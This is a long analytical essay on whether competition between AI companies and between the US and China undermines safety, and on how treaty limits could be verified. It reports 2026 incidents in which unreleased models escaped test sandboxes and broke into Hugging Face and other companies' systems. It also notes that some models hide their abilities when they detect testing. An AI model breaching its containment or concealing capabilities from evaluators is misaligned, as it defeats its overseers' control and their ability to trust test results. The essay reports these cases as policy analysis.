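Suppose one of the three companies slows down enough to finish a month later. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to about 25.7%, which makes the company's future worth 2.75% more. But the company loses 0.25% because its payoff comes later and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. These losses cancel the gain, so the company has no reason to slow down alone. If all three finish a month later, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to about 27.2%, and each company loses only the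 0.25% from the delay because nobody's odds of winning change.

Companies therefore race both because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan measures how much the prize contributes by removing these causes one at a time, but the result depends on the order. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction to 6% under the common rule. If each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%, or 44% when Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead.

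These percentages are weaker evidence about real companies than they seem. Gan sets the strength of the prize so that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability, so the prize accounts for whatever the other forces don't explain. The 5% for safety is also an assumption, and the 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk were below about 12%, no prize could make the companies race as fast as Gan assumes. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although the questions weren't specifically about a rapid takeoff.

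Gan finds that faster development can offset higher safety spending. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also raise their spending on capability to 75%. At the same safety share, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects little from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which calls for internal controls and outside audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed.

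### When two companies would slow down

In Gan's model, companies choose one speed and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading company gets ahead of that research. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

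The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. If the danger is small, both companies race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. If it is large, pacing is stable but racing unconditionally is not, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival is reckless. Faster safety research favours pacing because waiting for it slows companies down less.

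Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a company can keep a new model secret before releasing it, it can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to an example in which safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's progress does. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

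| Rate of disaster once a company is ahead of safety research | Longest period of secrecy at which both can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

The companies can therefore tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. But if there is any secrecy, a race is also possible, even in the bottom row.

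The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that hidden AI models can't cause a disaster before release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a company facing competition may release too early in order to be first, or may wait and let its rivals discover the dangers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, companies race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

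### How much companies spend on safety

No leading company publishes the share of its budget or computing power that goes to safety, so the evidence on spending is poor. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of published AI research concerned safety, but that figure includes university research and only covers the years up to 2022. Olson (2026) makes a rough estimate of staff numbers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and concludes that investment in safety roles is a "rounding error" compared with the money spent on more powerful systems.

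*How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses an AI model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. According to the essay, DeepMind should not be compared with the other two, because a list of papers and a company's front page serve different purposes. Companies also have a stronger reason to publish safety work than methods a rival could copy, so these counts probably overstate the share of research that is about safety.

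OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power in July 2023, when it said that over four years it would devote 20% of what it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this work never received that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 1.2% of the 2025 figure. The true share would have been somewhat higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

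A falling share doesn't mean that rivalry reduced safety spending, because a company with no competitors might also have bought far more chips than its safety researchers could use. Blaming racing would require a good estimate of what the company would have spent on safety without rivals, and nobody has one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies give clearer evidence about delay. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

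Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for changing its policy that were unrelated to competition. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible without government help. But it also said that Washington had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth. Rivalry between countries may therefore have weakened the company's policy indirectly, by making federal safety rules less likely.

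Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, makes its promises about highly capable models depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
| All relevant competitors can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
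| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor presses ahead with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |

People who worry about a race have the last situation in mind. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Gan's model partly supports this argument. If one of three companies nearly stopped capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, just 27% of the reduction from a common rule. But it would still fall, partly because the other two would slow down a little. Gan leaves out Anthropic's further worry that a company that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research.

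Another weakness of the promise to match competitors is that it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are being careful. If every company waited for such evidence, nobody would go first. *Racing to Ruin* describes a similar problem, in which better monitoring can sometimes make an early stop less likely because each side loses less by waiting for the other.

OpenAI adopted a narrower clause in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection.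 By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

These clauses don't show that companies have done what they reserved the right to do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections when it dropped the promise to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any company's safety commitments.

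### Less time for testing

Companies also appear to have cut testing time. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, it completed the tests in about a week to meet its launch date, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

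OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, which is plausible for routine checks. The companies also release models more often than in 2023, and each new model usually differs less from the one before. But automation doesn't explain why a launch date should decide when testing ends.

In summer 2026, testing AI models became dangerous. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped a controlled test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). All but about two involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

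The incidents show that safety precautions had fallen behind what the models could do, but not that rivalry was the reason. In the four cases Anthropic disclosed, the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistake, although one in less of a hurry might have caught it.

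### Pauses in the middle of the race

OpenAI's response is the best evidence that at least one company will slow down while its rivals continue. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

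Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, declined to match the delay. Four days earlier, it had published a 186-page report concluding that it could continue without a pause if it kept to the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors were watching them.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a written safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

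Both pauses followed a failure, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop because of a danger that tests had only predicted. Breaking into other companies also creates legal and commercial trouble that would slow a company even if it didn't care about wider risks. Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of caution in advance, because no incident forced it.

### What departing staff have said

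People who leave AI safety jobs often blame haste. When Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A former colleague told Fortune that by August of that year, nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI's long-term risks at OpenAI had left. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

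These people knew more about their companies than outsiders do, and some gave up valuable jobs. But satisfied employees don't usually publish their reasons for staying, so public accounts may overrepresent critics. A resignation can also move safety work from one company to another, as when Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. On 8 October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies altogether. If they did, those companies could have fewer staff willing to object.

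### What Washington requires

The federal government has required little of AI developers under any president. Biden's main requirement was an order on safety reports, which Trump later revoked. Biden's administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, whereas Britain had started its own with £100 million. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release, but no law required them to.

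Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute had never had the power to impose limits.

The centre kept much of its old work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome to American companies. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. So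 rivalry with China has also given the government a reason to pay for some safety testing, at least of Chinese models.

Rivalry doesn't fully explain the change in federal rules. Biden's officials also feared Chinese AI and restricted chip exports because of it, yet they asked American developers for safety reports. Trump faced the same rival but chose differently, though his order of June 2026 moved towards government testing after models had become much better at hacking.

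A developer that sells in both California and the European Union now faces more safety rules than it did in 2023, even though the federal order was cancelled. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. A company can't replace that cooperation by hiring more researchers, because it can't make the other country's researchers share what they know.

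### When caution costs little

In October 2026, Moonshot gave up some performance for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it was behind its American rivals. The Next Web reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made.

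The sacrifice was small, since few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and 81% is still a high score. Because anyone can download the model, someone could also train it on the missing material. But a Chinese company accepted a measured loss in performance in the middle of a race, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese developers will never hold back.

Some safety work helps a company compete. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, even though it had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the original had 175 billion. Similar training became standard across the industry.

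Other protections cost more than they earn, but not always by much. In a 2025 test, Anthropic found that filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons raised the computing needed to answer users by about 24%. They raised the share of ordinary requests wrongly refused by only about 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic later described the cost of its safeguards at that level as reasonable.

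Competition should do the least harm to safety precautions that customers notice. It is more dangerous for precautions involving models that only a company's own staff use, or rare disasters that no customer has experienced. Containing a model during internal tests is one such precaution, and containment failed in the summer of 2026.

### The strongest of the three effects

There is better evidence that rivalry makes companies less willing to accept delays for safety than that it reduces safety spending or weakens federal rules. Anthropic named its competitors as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI's testers had less time to work because of launch dates. Safety's share of spending could have fallen simply because companies bought chips so quickly. Officials have openly put winning ahead of federal safety requirements, but Biden's record shows that fear of China did not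 force them to.

Most of the documented pressure to avoid delay came from rival companies. The US government could relieve much of it by setting the same minimum testing period for every developer that sells in the United States, including Chinese ones. Chinese developers could still release models sooner in China.

Nobody knows how much delay the companies would accept without rivals. OpenAI's two known pauses in 2026 totaled 25 days, while Gan's best common rule would add 51 months. Gan's figure assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe, and someone who thinks the danger is much smaller would see far less reason to wait.

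## Whether the two governments can agree on limits

A US testing rule would not stop Chinese developers from going ahead at home, so slowing both countries would take an agreement between their governments. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Nothing either government has published about these meetings limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

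### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists Boeing aircraft, beef and a new Board of Trade, but does not mention AI. Four days after Trump left, the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said so, so the White House probably left AI out because it thought the aircraft mattered more to voters.

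The United States and China began earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. This time Bessent led the American side himself. He met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

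Xi arrived in Washington three days later. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the White House talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. At the time, Trump was saying publicly that he did not want new guardrails.

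The governments then published nearly identical descriptions of what they had agreed, but used different names for the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that name for the technology, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement about names. In both versions the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which commits neither side to doing anything.

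Both texts also promise a channel for incidents, but neither defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks. Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But someone in Beijing would have to answer the call and believe the warning. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

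### What the two sides say about Shenzhen

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Bessent had given a speech in New York to prepare for it. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

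The accounts of the meeting itself differ more than those from September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be. A day later, Bessent described an understanding about military AI. Neither the guardrails nor the understanding appears in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

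| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet does not mention AI | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | "AI" dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | More coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control |

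Beijing may well accept the military understanding, since Xi often says that humans must control AI. But Bessent described it in two ways in the interview reported by AsiaOne, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets in a small clash. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds would also count as involved. The promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it was clearer and both governments announced it.

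On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants to manage the dangers directly with Xi, without the United Nations. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi wants the UN to play an important part, so the two governments disagree about who should make any rules as well as what the rules should be.

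### Competition in the same weeks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improved relations. Bessent saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

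In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a pact with Japan, South Korea, Britain and other partners to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. China is not a member. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, had helped propose a Manhattan Project for AI a year earlier.

Some Chinese commentators doubt American motives for talking. Before the September summit, they argued that Washington wanted an AI dialogue because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Some Americans similarly suspect that Beijing talks about safety to get chips.

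Rivals can still agree on how to avoid accidents while they compete. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been colliding, agreed on rules for manoeuvring near each other. The rules worked fairly well, and both navies kept building ships. The dialogue and the incident channel are agreements of this kind. They could make an AI race less likely to end in war, but they would not slow it.

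### What a real limit would need

A limit on the pace of AI has to restrict developers in ways that inspectors can check. The simplest choice is a cap on the number of operations used to train a model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, proposed a draft treaty in November 2025 with a cap of 10^24 operations. Under the treaty, governments would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

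The cap would have to fall over time because algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 10^24 after two years. But a lower cap is harder to enforce, because a cheater can break it with a smaller site. The table assumes that an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

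| Size of a forbidden training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | About 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

The project in the first row needs as much power as some 30,000 American homes, while the one in the last row would fit in a large room. Jared Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A secret frontier project therefore need not be larger than the one in the first row.

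A cap on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, and Amodei now prefers one for American law. But a cap agreed between rivals would create a different problem, because each government would have to trust tests of models it had not built. Some models already hide their abilities when they detect a test, as China's own safety framework warns.

Verification, or checking that the other state is keeping an agreement, does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 6 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone and 3 if both race. Suppose inspectors catch a secret project with probability *q*, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 8 − 5*q* on average, which is less than the 6 from holding back if *q* is above 40%. If racing alone were worth 30, because the winner took nearly everything, inspectors would have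 to catch 89% of secret projects. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty are reasonable for someone who expects the winner to gain that much.

Research on verification has grown quickly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each state would want to cheat, and concludes that states could still verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology. Most proposals combine counting chips, inspecting data centres and checking what the chips compute.

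### Counting chips

An inspectorate could record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and later make random checks that it is where its owner says it is. Timing a chip's reply to a server can help with these checks. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 500 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer in its place.

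Counting chips can reveal smuggling and large undeclared stocks, but not how the chips are used. The count also has to be very accurate. The 29,000 chips in the first row of the table would provide less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025. They are about a fifth of the 140,000 chips that CNAS thought smugglers might have taken into China in 2024. Inspectors who started counting today would have to find the chips already sold, and Beijing would have to let them into the factories that make Chinese chips.

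This method is the closest to ready. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The obstacle is trust. Beijing summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its chips already contained such features. A tracking system that only Washington controlled would look like espionage to China, so both governments would need to examine the design.

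### Inspecting data centres

Satellites can already photograph construction sites, power lines and cooling equipment, so they are good at finding the giant data centres that companies now build. Their images reveal little about what happens inside, and a 4-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary office data centre or a factory.

Inspectors on site could count the chips and examine the cables between them. Training a large model usually requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, while answering customers' questions requires much less. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested that chips could be built to exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group. Such chips would be useful for running models but inefficient for training the largest ones.

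On-site inspection would not find an undeclared data centre. It is also becoming a less reliable way to tell whether a centre is training a model or serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the successful ones, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Governments could send people with cameras and seals within months, but they have no agreed procedures and no trained inspectors. Companies in each country would also worry that the other country's inspectors would steal their secrets.

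### Checking training runs

The most ambitious method checks the computation itself. Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out a version of it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a short fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data and the settings.
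3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. They repeat small pieces of the training from the developer's record and see whether the results match.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a company uses 2% of the chips in a monitored centre for hidden, forbidden work, inspectors who check 200 at random have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the offending chips. They could rerun the chips' work in a sealed facility that both sides had helped to build, and report only whether it had kept to the rules. That would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspectors could not check an AI system without seeing its secrets.

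But the method works only on monitored chips, and would not reveal a researcher who found a better algorithm using a few machines. Repeating a calculation on different hardware also gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small errors, which a cheater might exploit to hide something. Researchers have tested parts of the system, but nobody has shown that it can withstand a hostile government. Building the system into new chips would probably take years, though devices attached to existing chips might be ready sooner.

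*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several verification methods at once, because each has gaps. Of the six approaches it describes, one uses security features in chips, two use separate monitoring devices and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If three methods each had an even chance of catching a cheater, and worked independently, all three would fail only one time in eight. In practice the methods aren't fully independent, because a project that used undeclared chips in an undeclared building would escape several of them at once. People would then be the best hope of discovering it, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a great personal risk.

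### Why agreement may be out of reach

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after scientists defected, starting in 1989. Under an AI treaty without verification, one country could likewise cheat in secret while the more honest one fell behind.

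The precedent is a weaker argument against a treaty with inspections. A germ laboratory is easier to hide than a project to train the largest AI models, because the laboratory looks like a vaccine factory and needs little electricity, while the training needs rare chips and a great deal of power. Large training projects will become easier to hide as algorithms improve, so the danger of hidden work is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a slowdown of a few years.

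Distrust may be harder to overcome than concealment. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, which were unrelated to the weapons under discussion. Beijing also has reasons to doubt Washington, since the Geneva talks ended with a change of president and American chip rules change almost every year. If Trump signed an agreement without Senate approval, the next president could drop it.

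The governments also lack a shared vocabulary. When Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean all AI, a promise to limit it could cover anything from a spam filter to a machine more intelligent than humans. "Safety" is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word for it, *anquan*, also means "security". Negotiators could avoid this problem by limiting the number of chips or computing operations, but they would first have to agree on which danger the limits were meant to prevent.

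Neither president has asked for a limit, which is the most immediate obstacle to an agreement. Xi wants AI to stay under human control while it develops quickly, and Trump has said he will not allow strong regulation of it. Better inspection technology would not change either position by itself.

### Why it may still be possible

A few governments could track most new supplies of AI chips, much as inspectors track uranium, because production depends on a few companies. Negotiators of the biological weapons treaty had no comparable supply to track. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those chips need.

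That opportunity may not last. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips Washington allows it to buy, because it wants to build its own. Once Chinese factories make most of China's AI chips, only Beijing will know how many there are. Export controls may delay that shift, though they also encourage the two countries' supply chains to separate. An agreement to count chips would be easier to reach before they do.

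Enemies have also accepted intrusive inspections before. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 let American inspectors live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for up to 13 years. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, without seeing how the Soviets built the missiles inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Inspectors at the gates of chip factories could work in a similar way. Limits on AI would be a little harder to verify, because a missile is easier to count than a chip and cannot improve after it leaves the factory.

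Reagan and Gorbachev could agree because each had come to believe that a nuclear war would be a disaster for his own country. The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to describe a shared danger in AI. The Chinese framework warns of losing control of systems that improve themselves, and Bessent told his New York audience that new areas of risk management would be needed as the technology advanced. If either government came to see loss of control as a likely result of racing, it would want the other to hold back too, whatever it thought of the other's intentions.

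The dialogue could prepare for that. Officials who compare how they test models might agree on a few shared tests for dangerous abilities. Any cap based on abilities would require such tests. They could also decide what counts as an incident and practise reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on regular work between officials as an attempt to make stability last. Talks that outlast the two presidents' friendship would be an improvement on those in Geneva.

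Governments can develop ways to verify limits on AI before they agree on what those limits should be. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked Washington to support this work. It would cost very little compared with a data centre and would not slow American developers. If a serious accident then persuaded both presidents to limit AI, they would not have to wait years for a way to check each other's compliance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, as host, has asked the other members not to try to govern AI.
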